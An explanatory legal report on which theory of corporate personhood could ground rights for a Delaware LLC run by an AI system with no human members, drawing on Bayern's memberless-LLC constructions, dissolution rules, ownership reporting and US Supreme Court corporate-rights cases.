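# Which theory of legal personhood could ground rights for entities controlled by AI

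## Legal persons, their rights and the question an AI-run entity raises

A legal person is anything that can hold rights or duties in its own name. Human beings are legal persons, and lawyers call them natural persons in that role. Companies, foundations, universities and cities are also legal persons, usually called artificial persons, or juristic persons in more technical writing.

Lawyers traditionally credit Pope Innocent IV with the idea of the *persona ficta*, roughly "fictional person", which explained around 1250 how a monastery could hold certain rights. Innocent added that a monastery has no soul, so its rights differ in kind from a human being's, as Hoel and Aguirre recount in *The Rights Monster* (2026), a working paper that argues against personhood for AI.

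Companies hold many rights, including some against the state, and lawyers have disagreed for about two centuries over why. The disagreement could stay mostly academic while people owned and ran every company. It becomes practical once an AI system can run one, because several of the standard reasons for giving companies rights concern the people inside them.

### A bakery and its parts

Suppose Joan and Peter open a bakery in Delaware as a limited liability company, or LLC, a US form whose internal rules come mostly from a contract the owners write, called the operating agreement. To create the LLC, they file a certificate with the Secretary of State, giving the bakery's name and the address of an agent in the state who will accept legal papers for it. Under the Delaware Code, the bakery is then a separate legal entity until somebody cancels the certificate. The bakery owns the ovens, holds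 the lease and owes the mill for last month's flour. It can sue the mill over bad flour, and it can be sued by a customer who breaks a tooth on an olive stone.

Joan and Peter are the bakery's members, meaning its owners. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* defines an LLC as a company "having 1 or more members", and a member can be a human, another company, a trust or a government. By default the members run the business, and whoever owns more than half of the profits makes the final decision. The Act also lets them use the operating agreement to put a manager in charge of the company's decisions. The manager could be Joan, or an outsider they hire, such as Ahmed. Since a bakery cannot act or think by itself, courts also need rules, which lawyers call attribution, for treating somebody's act, knowledge or intent as the bakery's. Under these rules, when Ahmed orders flour as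 manager, the order counts as the bakery's.

Delaware's LLC Act requires a manager to be a "person", and its long list of persons, which includes human beings and foreign governments, does not mention software. An AI system therefore probably cannot be the manager of an ordinary Delaware LLC today. But in practice a human manager can keep the title and let software make every decision.

Limited liability means that members lose at most what they put in. Say Joan and Peter each invested $20,000, and a customer wins a $300,000 judgment against the bakery, whose assets are worth $90,000. The customer can collect the $90,000 but not the other $210,000, and the siblings lose their investment but keep their houses. Under the Delaware Code, the debts of an LLC are "solely" the company's, and nobody owes them just for being a member or manager. But if Ahmed drives the delivery van into a cyclist,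 he is still liable for his own bad driving. Joan can also agree to guarantee a debt, and in cases of abuse a court may make members pay anyway, which lawyers call piercing the veil.

### Capacity, constitutional rights and moral status

Someone who asks whether a company "is really a person" may be asking about its legal capacity, its constitutional rights or its moral status. Much confusion comes from assuming that the answer to one of these questions is also the answer to the others.

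Legal capacity gives a company the ordinary powers it uses to do business, which are to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It usually comes from a statute, which can limit it. For example, a Delaware LLC may carry on any lawful business except banking. Pollman (2010) points out in *Reconceiving Corporate Personhood* that English courts had recognised these powers in companies long before American judges began describing companies as persons for constitutional purposes.

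A constitutional right limits what the state may do. If police want to go through the bakery's office files, it matters whether the protection against unreasonable searches covers the bakery as well as Joan. The bakery's power to buy flour doesn't help it, and its status as a legal person doesn't help much either. On Pollman's account, that status means only that a company can hold rights, and a court still has to work out which ones.

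A thing has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that someone could wrong the thing itself and not only its owners. Few people think a bakery suffers when it closes, although Joan may. The philosopher John Dewey wanted to keep such considerations out of the legal meaning of "person". In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926), he held that the word "signifies what law makes it signify". He compared this to calling a wine dry, which nobody thinks is a mistake even though the wine has none of the properties of dry solids. Eric Orts of the Wharton School quotes the comparison in *People and Persons* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

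History supports Dewey, since the law has denied personhood to beings with moral worth and granted it to things without it. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, notes that slaves were property in Roman law, whereas today a river in New Zealand and temples in India are legal persons. Chesterman divides the reasons for recognising a person into instrumental ones, such as simplifying trade or assigning responsibility, and inherent ones, which rest on moral worth. The bakery is a person for instrumental reasons. Hoel and Aguirre draw a similar distinction and argue that a being deserves the rights of a natural person only if it has a unified conscious life that lasts over time.

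Whether any AI system meets that test is a serious question, but the answer would not determine whether a company can enforce a contract. Companies have enforced contracts for centuries without anyone supposing they were conscious. The following sections therefore cover capacity and constitutional rights, not moral status.

The claimant in each case is a company run by an AI system, not the system itself. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four US states that prohibit AI personhood, but such a ban does not obviously stop a company from being a legal person when software makes its decisions. They see this as the danger, arguing that an AI agent that entirely runs a company has the company's rights in practice, whatever the law calls the agent.

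### Three theories of why companies have rights

Under the concession theory, a company exists only because the state allows it to, and it has only the rights the state grants it, whether few or many.

On the aggregate theory, a company's rights are the rights of the people who make it up, usually its members. The company is a device they use to jointly hold and defend what already belongs to them.

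Under the real entity theory, an organisation is an agent distinct from its members, and its rights belong to the organisation itself. When the state registers an organisation, it recognises an agent that already exists rather than creating one.

Judges have seldom had to choose among these, because every company before them had people in it. In the example of the police at the bakery's office, the state registered the bakery, the files contain Joan and Peter's business, and the bakery has habits and plans that would survive if Peter sold his share. A judge inclined to protect the files could rely on any or all of these facts. The US Supreme Court has behaved in roughly this way. Pollman finds that it moved between the three pictures with no consistent approach, and that the cases have in common only the protection of the individuals behind the company. Margaret Blair and Pollman similarly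 write in *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) that the nineteenth-century Court gave companies rights when it thought this necessary to protect an identifiable set of human beings.

People have still argued fiercely over particular rights, but those arguments concerned entities with human beings involved somewhere. Without them, the three theories diverge. The entity still has the registration that matters under the concession theory, but it no longer has the people whose rights it was supposed to carry under the aggregate theory. Under the real entity theory, everything depends on whether an organisation whose decisions come from software is still an agent, which the theory's early defenders had no reason to ask.

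Several scholars distinguish AI systems from companies and other familiar artificial persons. Chesterman observes that the familiar artificial persons are all groups of human actors. Orts likewise contrasts a company, which consists at least partly of living people, with an AI system, which consists of processed traces of what people said and made in the past. Banaś (2025), in *Ontology of Legal Personhood*, treats AI, animals and natural features as newcomers that challenge theories designed around companies.

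The river in New Zealand is a weaker precedent than it may seem for a legal person with nobody inside it, because humans must speak for it in court and decide what is in its interests. By contrast, an AI-run company can make its own decisions and probably its own legal arguments.

### The test company and its four claims

This report tests each theory on an invented example, an online shop that its founder registered as an LLC in Delaware. She is its only human member. An AI system chooses the stock, sets the prices, writes the advertisements, answers customers and pays suppliers from the company's account. The founder then withdraws, and the shop keeps trading.

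Most of this already happens. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, where an AI agent named Luna chooses the inventory, sets prices and hires the employees. The people behind the shop set it up as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage, whereas the test company's founder has left. The law may also change soon, since a draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a special type of company for AI agents to manage.

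Under the Delaware Code, an LLC dissolves when it has no members, unless a new member joins within 90 days or another period set by the operating agreement. So the test company in the opening example either still has a non-human member, such as another company, or has no members and will dissolve unless one joins in time. Even after an LLC dissolves, whoever winds it up can bring and defend lawsuits in its name while settling its debts.

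The shop makes four claims:

1. It wants to enforce a contract. A supplier took payment for 2,000 desk lamps and delivered none, and the shop sues to get its money back.
2. It wants to resist a search. Police who suspect that some of the stock is stolen demand the shop's server logs without a warrant, and the shop refuses.
3. It wants a court to strike down a ban on its political advertising. The state has forbidden AI-run companies to pay for political advertisements, and the shop wants to campaign against a tax on home deliveries.
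4. It wants a hearing before the state dissolves it. Officials propose to close the shop by letter, and the shop asks to put its case first.

The lamp contract claim depends on legal capacity. The fact that software agreed to the contract is not much of an obstacle. Chesterman notes that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and similar laws already validate deals made by electronic agents, without treating the machine as a person. The other three claims are against the state and depend on constitutional rights to protection from unreasonable searches, freedom of speech, and due process. Due process requires the state to follow a fair procedure before it takes something away.

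Each claim has an obvious beneficiary in a human company, but the beneficiaries are harder to identify in the test company. If the supplier keeps the money, the shop's creditors and the customers waiting for lamps may lose out. The logs hold the customers' data as well as the shop's. No human with a view about delivery taxes wrote the political advertisement, but humans would read it. The hearing would protect a going business and a bank balance that may ultimately belong to nobody in particular. How far these substitute interests can support the claims depends on the theory, and the answer may differ among the four claims.

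### The order of the questions

It is tempting to start with the theories, and probably a mistake. Dewey, whom Chesterman quotes on this, thought that courts often manage without any theory of personality and that reaching for one had more than once got in the way of deciding a case. An ordinary investigation may turn up a human owner after all, or a statute may already give the company what it wants, and then the judge can stop. If neither happens, a judge has to know exactly which right is at stake before a theory is of any use. Questions about who pays for harm come after the theories, because a company that can hold rights but cannot pay for damage may be a reason to attach conditions to the rights. The sections that follow take the questions in this order:

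1. Does any human being stand behind the entity, and can it lawfully carry on if none does?
2. Which right is it claiming, and can an artificial person hold that right at all?
3. Did the state grant the right, and may the state limit it or take it back, as the concession theory implies?
4. If rights come from members, as on the aggregate theory, whose right is the company asserting?
5. Is the organisation an agent of its own, as the real entity theory requires, when software makes its decisions?
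6. Does the claim have other support, from the purpose its property serves, from the people who would hear its speech, or from the consequences of refusing?
7. Who pays when the company does harm, and whom can the state punish?
8. What should a statute on AI-run companies provide, and how should a judge or legislator assess one?
9. Taking the answers together, which theory supports which right?

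## Establishing whether any human stands behind the entity

The founder of the test company has withdrawn, but a human may still stand behind the shop. She may have sold her interest to a cousin, put another company in her place, or given up her vote and kept the profits. A judge therefore needs to find out who the members are now, who can change the AI system's instructions, and who would receive the money if the shop closed. In Joan and Peter's bakery, the answer to all three questions is Joan and Peter, but in an AI-run company the answers can differ from one another.

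### Tracing the members

The arrangements in this table run from the most human involvement to the least.

| Arrangement | What a reader finds in the membership papers | Who can overrule the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Human members with an AI manager | Living people listed as members, and a manager who leaves every decision to software | The members, by vote |
| A chain of companies ending in humans | A company listed as the member, whose own papers lead to other companies and finally to people | The people at the end of the chain |
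| One passive human member | A single living person who takes no part in the business | That person, unless the operating agreement blocks changes |
| Companies that own each other | Company A listed as the member of company B, and B as the member of A | No human member |
| No member at all | A record of the last member leaving, and no replacement | Nobody, until someone winds the company up |

To place a company in the table, a researcher starts with its list of members, which is normally in the operating agreement or attached to it. The researcher then gets the list for every member that is not a human being, and so on. Each line of inquiry ends at living people, at a body that by its nature has no members (such as a foundation), at a company that has already come up, or at a company whose last member has left. An LLC can have several members, so one line may end at a living person while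 another leads back to a company already traced. In that case a human does stand behind the company, though perhaps with a 1 percent share.

Finding a human name does not settle whether a human stands behind the entity, because the named person may have no power over it. Shawn Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) describes a hypothetical LLC with 1,000 members who barely know one another and were each paid a small sum to join. The operating agreement leaves the business to software, and any new decision or amendment requires 990 votes. Twenty members have already promised, for another small payment, to vote no. That leaves at most 980 yes votes, so no decision or amendment can pass. Four friends could get much the same result by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere.

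Bayern calls the arrangement fragile when the founder stays on as the only member, because by default she can rewrite the operating agreement whenever she likes and take the gains for herself. She can limit this power, however, for instance by requiring an outsider's approval for every amendment. The amendment clause is therefore the part of the agreement to read first.

The opposite problem arises when human members or managers have full power but don't use it. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern, Burri and colleagues suggest asking how often the managers consult the system, on what matters, and how often they cite its output as the reason for a decision. The answers won't be in the membership papers and don't change who owns the company, but they matter to any theory that depends on who really makes the organisation's decisions.

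### The founder who withdraws

Bayern's method for leaving an LLC without any members has four steps:

1. The founder files the usual papers and becomes the only member of a new LLC.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as a particular software system determines.
3. She transfers to the LLC the equipment the system runs on, along with any intellectual property that would let somebody else control it.
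4. She withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The software's output now counts as the company's decision, because the operating agreement provides for this and no member remains to amend it. The software could be as simple as an online broker of cloud storage, provided that a court can verify what its output was. Without some way to hire a lawyer, it would lose every lawsuit by default, but the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before she leaves.

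Bayern claims only that such a company would have ordinary legal capacity, and treats its constitutional rights as a separate question that the method does not settle.

The serious dispute is about the founder's withdrawal. Nobody disputes that one person can form an LLC or that an LLC can own equipment. An agreement to follow software may be too vague to enforce, but Bayern argues that courts already enforce much vaguer contracts.

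#### The 90-day rule

More than twenty states base their LLC laws on NCCUSL's *Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2006), a model statute that a national body of lawyers drafted for states to adopt. Under this act, as in Delaware, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Florida Statutes' *Events causing dissolution* (2023) and Utah Code's *Events causing dissolution* contain the same rule, but the company survives if the people entitled to most of its payouts agree to admit a new member and that member joins. California also uses 90 days, according to the text that the law firm KEYTLaw reproduces, but when a sole member dies, that member's interest can pass to the heirs.

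The exception for payout holders matters because, under the uniform act, a member who withdraws loses her vote but normally keeps her right to a share of the payouts. A founder who has followed all four steps may therefore still be entitled to the profits, and she can bring in a new member of her choice within the 90 days. If she wants no human to have any stake in the company, she also has to give away her right to payouts.

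#### Whether the operating agreement can change the rule

The text of the uniform act supports Bayern here. It lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The list covers dissolution by court order and the duty to wind up a dissolved company, but not the 90-day rule. The official comment, which Bayern quotes, treats everything in the dissolution section as a default rule except dissolution by a court or by the state's filing office. On its face, then, the act lets an agreement replace 90 days with 90 years or drop the limit.

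New York's statute supports Bayern's argument less. In a shorter piece, *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern reads it as explicitly permitting an LLC to have no members for 180 days or another period set by its agreement. But in the full clause, which the New York State Senate publishes, that period is a deadline. The company avoids dissolution if, before the deadline, the last member's legal representative agrees in writing to continue it and to admit a new member. The new membership then counts from the day the old one ended, so in law there was never a gap. Even if a founder set the deadline at 500 years, the company's survival would depend on somebody eventually joining it.

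The uniform act poses a further difficulty because it defines an operating agreement as the agreement of all the members, including a sole member. Once the founder leaves, no member remains as a party to the agreement that gives the software its authority. Bayern can correctly answer that the act binds the company itself to the agreement. But the drafters seem to have assumed that a company would always have members or soon find some. Elsewhere they comment that certain changes to the default rules, such as keeping a dead person on as a member, make no sense, and a judge could conclude the same about a permanently memberless company.

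If the founder's clause fails, the company dissolves but continues to exist while it winds up, which means paying its debts, collecting what others owe it and distributing what is left. Bayern points out that this can take years and that people who are not members can do it, perhaps with software making the decisions. Under the uniform act, however, the job goes first to the last member's legal representative. If the representative declines, the payout holders can appoint someone, and in some circumstances a court can. A human is therefore most likely to become involved again at dissolution.

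### Two companies that own each other

Bayern's other construction avoids the 90-day rule by making sure that each company always has a member:

1. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and is at first the only member of each.
2. She gives each an operating agreement that leaves its decisions to software.
3. She has A admit B as a member, and B admit A.
4. She withdraws from both.

B is now A's only member, and A is B's only member. Both companies therefore have a member, but no human owns any part of either. Corporate law partly guards against such circular ownership. In Delaware, for example, a corporation's shares carry no votes while another corporation that it controls owns them. LLC statutes typically have no such rule, and Bayern adds that one would make little difference, since neither company ever needs to vote.

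This method is probably safer for the founder than leaving one LLC with no members, because it does not rely on a disputed reading of a dissolution clause. But each company depends on the other's survival. Under the uniform act, a company stops being a member of an LLC when the company ceases to exist. If creditors or the state end A, B loses its only member and its 90 days begin.

When two LLCs own each other, the papers of either one show only an ordinary LLC with a corporate parent. Seeing the circular ownership requires both companies' papers, and Bayern notes that these would be harder to get if the companies were formed in different states. A judge who finds that an LLC's sole member is another LLC should therefore always check who owns the second one.

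### Whether courts would accept the result

Bayern's main critic is Matthew Scherer, who argued in blog posts and a 2019 article in the *Nevada Law Journal* that courts would not let an LLC carry on after its only member leaves. Bayern's essay is a reply to Scherer, and this section relies on its account of his objections.

Scherer argues from the text of LLC statutes that legislatures assumed people would be involved. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, so in Scherer's view a company with no members is no longer an LLC. Scherer also points out that the statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which suggests that the legislature expected humans to be in charge.

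Bayern replies that New York's definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and that another section of the same statute allows for a period without members. If the definition permits a short gap, it cannot determine how long a gap may last. The uniform act's drafters have also had a rule since 1953 against putting substantive requirements in definitions. Legislatures use "his or her" loosely, and companies have managed other companies in New York for decades despite those pronouns.

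These are good answers to the argument from definitions. Bayern's broader claim, that modern statutes already accept memberless companies, is weaker. The main evidence is the "shelf" LLC, which a lawyer registers in advance and keeps until a client needs it. Bayern says the uniform act expressly allows an LLC to be created this way. But NCCUSL's list of the 2006 act's new features describes the ability to "pre-file" a certificate before there is a member, and the company did not come into existence until somebody joined. The 2013 revision is stricter still, and requires a member before an LLC can form. Virginia is a better example for Bayern, since its statute provides for an LLC with no members at the start and sets no default time limit for finding one after the last member leaves.

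Scherer also objects that the result is absurd, and that courts do not read statutes to produce absurd results. Bayern answers with an example in which a robot uses its LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot lives there and sue. Bayern sees no principle of justice or efficiency that calls for giving the house back to the seller, who would also keep the money, or for having the state auction it. Bayern also doubts that the neighbours have a legal claim, because nobody has wronged them. If the robot commits fraud, the law can deal with the fraud.

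History also supports Bayern to some extent. Lawyers once thought it strange for a company to have a single owner. Bayern and colleagues cite *Salomon v Salomon*, the 1897 case in which the English courts recognised a "one person" company with little difficulty, although many people had believed the statute was never meant to allow it. Vermont has since authorised LLCs that run wholly or partly on blockchain technology. Bayern also thinks it would be very hard to draw a line between an LLC with no members and one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously.

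The comparison with single-owner companies is limited, however, because a memberless company, unlike Salomon's, has no owner whom a court could question, punish or order to act. The argument about who could sue is also much weaker in the test company's four claims than against uninvolved neighbours, because the supplier or the state is already a party to those claims and can raise the company's lack of members as a defence without a separate right to sue.

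Bayern's method needs only one state to accept it, because other states generally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state where it was formed. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has warned that competition between states for company registrations makes it more likely that one will. But a state that recognises a company's internal arrangements does not have to give the company any particular right.

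### German, Swiss and British company law

Bayern and colleagues looked for similar gaps in German, Swiss and UK law as it stood in 2017. They found that these countries leave less room than American LLC statutes do, largely because they require a human to hold office.

A German limited company, or GmbH, needs a member when it forms but can lose its only member later, for example by acquiring or inheriting all of its own shares. German scholars have argued about the result, which they call the *Keinmann-GmbH* or "no-man company", since Max Hachenburg wrote about it in 1915. Hachenburg thought such a company could last indefinitely. Others hold that any transaction that would create one is void. The prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

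One of the main German arguments against a permanent no-man company is that it has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues observe that this argument is much weaker if software can make them. The other objections remain, including the worry that people would use the form to get around foundation law. More importantly, a GmbH's director must be a natural person, so an AI system could run the business only with a human in the director's post, unless the constitutional challenge to that rule succeeds.

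Both of Bayern's constructions fail in Switzerland, because a corporation there may not own all of its own shares and the same reasoning rules out circular ownership through a subsidiary. Swiss corporations and LLCs must also have at least one human director or managing officer. That person could let the AI system decide everything, but a court might well treat this as improper delegation and hold the director liable for the system's decisions. A Swiss foundation never has members, but it still needs a human board and is under permanent state supervision.

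A British company must have at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership (LLP) needs only two members and no board, and both members may be companies. The members could agree that the LLP will act as an AI system determines. Bayern and colleagues think this would probably work.

They also consider what would happen if both members of an LLP left at once. British law has no rule that automatically closes an LLP with no members. It does make a member personally liable for letting the LLP carry on for more than six months with fewer than two members, but if both have left, there is no member to hold liable. The arrangement would still be unstable. A creditor could ask a court to wind the LLP up, and with no members to sign its accounts, the LLP would fall behind on its filings until the registrar struck it off.

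A human director is easy to find in the records, and a court can hold that person responsible, which is an advantage over the American position. But the director's name does not prove that a human makes the decisions, and in a chain of companies it does not show whether any human is an owner.

### What public records reveal about owners

American public records contain very little about who owns an LLC. The certificate that creates a Delaware LLC does not have to name its members. The operating agreement, where the members and the software's role would appear, is private.

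States that follow the uniform act closely also require a report every year or two. The report must name at least one member if members manage the company, or at least one manager if managers do. The uniform act treats any LLC that is not manager-managed as member-managed, so a memberless company run by software would have no truthful name to enter. A blank space or an unfamiliar name in these reports is worth following up.

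The federal government briefly planned to collect much more. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, companies had to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. An interim rule in March 2025 exempted companies formed in the United States. On August 11, 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced a final rule that makes the exemption permanent, in the press release *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz report in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that the rule took effect on August 14.

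FinCEN will also delete the information it already holds about people it reasonably believes are US persons. The Treasury justifies the change by saying that the requirement burdened millions of law-abiding small businesses, and it maintains that the change does not compromise national security. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, only certain companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in a US state must still report. They must name their foreign owners but not their American ones.

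Because the test company is a Delaware LLC, it does not have to file a federal ownership report, so a judge cannot expect to find its founder in FinCEN's database. If the founder had formed the company abroad and registered it in California, the government might still require the names of any foreign owners.

Bayern treats this privacy as a practical reason why courts could not stop memberless companies. An opponent would have to discover the arrangement and prove it, and the people behind it could meanwhile rewrite the agreement or list a false member. This is a fair point about a company that nobody has reason to investigate, but it has less force when the company goes to court. The other side can then ask for the operating agreement and question the person who claims to act for the company. Since the agreement is easy to rewrite, the judge should ask for every dated version, along with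 bank records and the details of anyone who can log in and change the AI system's instructions.

### Classifying the test company

On the facts so far, the test company has no members. The founder was its only human member, she has withdrawn, and nobody has produced a replacement. The company dissolves once Delaware's 90-day period, or whatever other period the operating agreement sets, runs out. A very long period would raise the same doubts as in New York, since Delaware's definition of an LLC also requires a member.

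Several kinds of evidence would change the classification:

- **A signed paper admitting another company before the founder left.** The shop then has a member, and the judge should trace that company's owners. If they are human, the shop belongs with the chains of companies. If the other company's only member is the shop, the two own each other.
- **No clear notice of withdrawal.** Under the uniform act, a member leaves when the company knows or has notice that she wants to. If the founder merely stopped logging in, she is probably still a member, though a passive one. If she told only the AI system, the judge must decide whether the system's knowledge counts as the company's.
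- **Continued payments to the founder.** These might show that she never left, or that she left but kept her right to the profits. In the latter case the shop has no member but does have a human being with a financial interest in it.
- **A password that still works.** If the founder can change what the AI system does, she controls the shop in practice, whatever the papers say about membership.

The classification already affects the four claims. Even a dissolved shop can pursue the lamp claim while it winds up. It also still holds its server logs, so the dispute over the search remains. The advertising claim is much harder, since a company that exists only to close its affairs can hardly justify campaigning against a delivery tax. The officials' letter may only confirm a dissolution that has already happened. If so, the shop could usefully dispute at the hearing only whether it has in fact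 been dissolved.

If the shop has not dissolved, a court still has to decide how much the absence of people affects its constitutional claims. Bayern and colleagues describe three possible answers. A court might hold that legal personhood is enough, whether or not any human is behind the company. It might hold that companies have constitutional rights only because humans act through them, so a company with no humans has no such rights. Or it might decide each right separately, for example by letting the shop defend its property but denying it free speech rights in an election campaign.

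## Establishing which right is claimed and whether artificial persons can hold it

American courts mostly decide each right separately, which is the last of the possibilities that Bayern and colleagues describe. *Constitutional Personhood* (Robinson, 2016) traces how the Supreme Court has treated companies, foreigners and people convicted of felonies, and finds that it has considered one right and one kind of claimant at a time, with no common test. The justices have relied on the wording of a right, its history, its purpose, or an unstated idea of who belongs to the political community. A judge will therefore find no answer in American law to whether the test company "has rights" in general, but will find a good deal on whether it can resist a search.

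Robinson considers this a flaw, because the Court has given different groups different rights on inconsistent grounds. Robinson proposes that courts always ask what a right is for and whether the claimant fits that purpose. That would make the decisions more consistent, but courts would still need a separate answer for each right.

### What US companies have and lack

Most of the cases in this table come from *Corporate Personhood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations*, in which Adam Winkler, a law professor at UCLA, goes through two centuries of Supreme Court decisions.

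| Right | Position of US companies | Case and year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping property and a charter that the state cannot rewrite at will | Have it | *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) |
| Due process and equal protection under the Fourteenth Amendment | Have both | Usually credited to *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886); stated outright in *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith* (1889) |
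| The privileges of a state's citizens when doing business in other states | Lack it | *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839) |
| Protection from unreasonable searches | Have a weaker form | *Hale v. Henkel* (1906); *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) |
| Refusing to give evidence against oneself | Lack it | *Hale v. Henkel* (1906); *Braswell v. United States* (1988) |
| Protection from a second trial for the same offence | Have it | *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) |
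| Political speech | Have it | *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) for ballot questions; *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) for candidate elections |
| Religious exercise under a federal statute | Have it where a law burdens the owners' beliefs | *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) |
| "Personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act | Lack it | *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) |

The Fourteenth Amendment entry has two cases because of a mistake. In *Santa Clara*, a railroad challenged a California tax, and the Court ruled for it on state law, expressly without deciding the constitutional question. But the official who published the Court's opinions wrote in his summary that corporations were persons under the amendment. Later opinions, *Beckwith* among the first, cited the case as if it had decided the point. One of the most secure rights on the list has no agreed theory behind it, since,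 according to Winkler, no opinion of the Court has ever explained why the amendment covers corporations.

### Whether the text reaches artificial persons

Two tests let a judge resolve some claims without deciding what a company is. One is whether the words of the statute or constitutional clause include artificial persons.

*FCC v. AT&T* is the clearest example. In 2004 AT&T told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it might have overcharged the government under a programme for schools and libraries. The FCC investigated, collected invoices, emails and employees' names, and settled with the company for $500,000. A trade association of AT&T's competitors then requested the file under the Freedom of Information Act, which makes federal records public unless an exemption applies. The FCC agreed to withhold commercial secrets and details that identified individuals.

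AT&T also wanted protection for itself. One exemption covers law enforcement records whose release would invade "personal privacy". AT&T argued that "personal" must include corporations because the relevant definition of "person" does. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision 8 to 0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc*.

Writing for the Court, Chief Justice Roberts (2011) pointed out that adjectives often take on different meanings from their nouns, as "corny" has from "corn". People also use "personal" to mean the opposite of business, as in personal and business expenses. The rest of the statute supported this reading. Congress had already used "personal privacy" in an exemption for personnel and medical files, and it used "person" in the exemption for trade secrets, where it wanted to protect companies. Roberts didn't need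 a theory of the corporation to reach this reading, and he left open how much privacy companies have under the Constitution.

The test works the same way when software runs the company. In federal statutes, "person" normally includes companies and associations as well as individuals, and an LLC with an AI manager is still a company. A phrase that excludes AT&T also excludes the test company. The only complication is membership, since a company that has lost its last member may no longer be an LLC.

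The wording settles much less for constitutional rights. A single use of "person" in the Fifth Amendment governs the ban on second trials, the privilege against self-incrimination and the guarantee of due process, yet companies have all but the privilege. The word "citizens" has also given mixed results. In 1809 the Court let a bank sue in federal court under a clause about citizens of different states, based on its members' citizenship. Thirty years later, in *Bank of Augusta*, it refused to consider the members' citizenship when banks relied on another clause about citizens.

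The drafting history of the Fourteenth Amendment doesn't help either. Roscoe Conkling, a railroad lawyer who had sat on the drafting committee, told the Court in the 1880s that the committee had changed "citizens" to "person" to protect corporations. Winkler reports that the historian Howard Jay Graham later checked the committee's journal, found no such change, and called Conkling's story a forgery.

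### Whether the right is purely personal

The other test comes from a footnote in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that some guarantees are "purely personal" and therefore unavailable to companies and other organisations. Whether a guarantee is purely personal depends on its "nature, history, and purpose". The case concerned a Massachusetts law that made it a crime for companies to spend money on ballot questions that did not materially affect their business. Several companies, including the bank, wanted to campaign against a graduated income tax on individuals, and they won, mainly because the majority thought the public had an interest in hearing them.

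The Court's standard example is the privilege against self-incrimination, which historically protected individuals. The rule that companies cannot use it dates from *Hale v. Henkel*. During an investigation of the tobacco trust, a grand jury demanded testimony and business papers from Edwin Hale, an officer of one of the companies involved. The justices held that companies have some protection against unreasonable searches but none against self-incrimination. They reasoned that Hale could refuse to incriminate himself but could not refuse on the company's behalf, because the company was somebody else. They added that a state which grants a company special privileges may ask whether it has abused them.

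Winkler notes that *Hale* treats the company as an association of individuals when it discusses searches and as a separate being when it discusses self-incrimination. The opinion is therefore a poor guide to what a company is. The purpose of the privilege against self-incrimination is a simpler reason to deny it to companies, as *Hale* did. The privilege exists so that officials cannot force human beings to convict themselves, and a company has no mind to put under that pressure.

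A company needs a person to hand over its records, however, and doing so may incriminate that person. Randy Braswell had bought and sold equipment, land and timber as a sole proprietor for 15 years before he moved the business into two Mississippi corporations. When a grand jury demanded the corporations' records, he objected that producing them would incriminate him personally. Handing over a document can itself be evidence, because it shows that the document exists and who had it. Rehnquist, writing for the Court in *Braswell v. United States*, held that the custodian of a company's records cannot refuse on this ground. According to the encyclopedia entry *Braswell v. United States 487 U.S. 99 (1988)*, four justices dissented, and Braswell would have won if he had never incorporated.

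It made no difference that Braswell was the sole shareholder. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts that the lower courts had rejected an exception for a company so small that it is merely its owner under another name. LLCs get no exception either. The U.S. Department of Justice, in a 2019 brief, quotes a district court that applied the rule to them by name.

An AI-run company fits this rule more easily than Braswell's did. If software keeps the server logs and can send them, no human incriminates herself by producing them. If the founder still keeps them for the company, she is in Braswell's position and would probably have to hand them over.

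### How courts recognise a legal person

Both tests assume that the claimant is already a legal person. The legal scholar Nadia Banteka studied how American judges decide whether a claimant is one. Banteka searched decisions since 1809 for phrases such as "legal person" and "juridical entities", excluded cases about fetuses, and was left with 53. Ten came from the Supreme Court, 22 from lower federal courts and 21 from state courts. Banteka then labelled each ground the judges relied on and merged labels with the same meaning, which left 32.

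The most common ground was a statute that makes the entity a person, which appeared in 47 percent of the cases. The ability to sue and be sued appeared in 40 percent, and in 15 percent the judges found that a statute covered the entity by implication. Academic writing on AI personhood concentrates on autonomy, intelligence and awareness, but judges hardly mention them. Autonomy appeared in only one decision, or 2 percent of the cases.

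The order varied somewhat by court. Lower state courts relied on statutes in 67 percent of their cases, while federal trial courts mentioned the ability to sue most often, in 50 percent of theirs.

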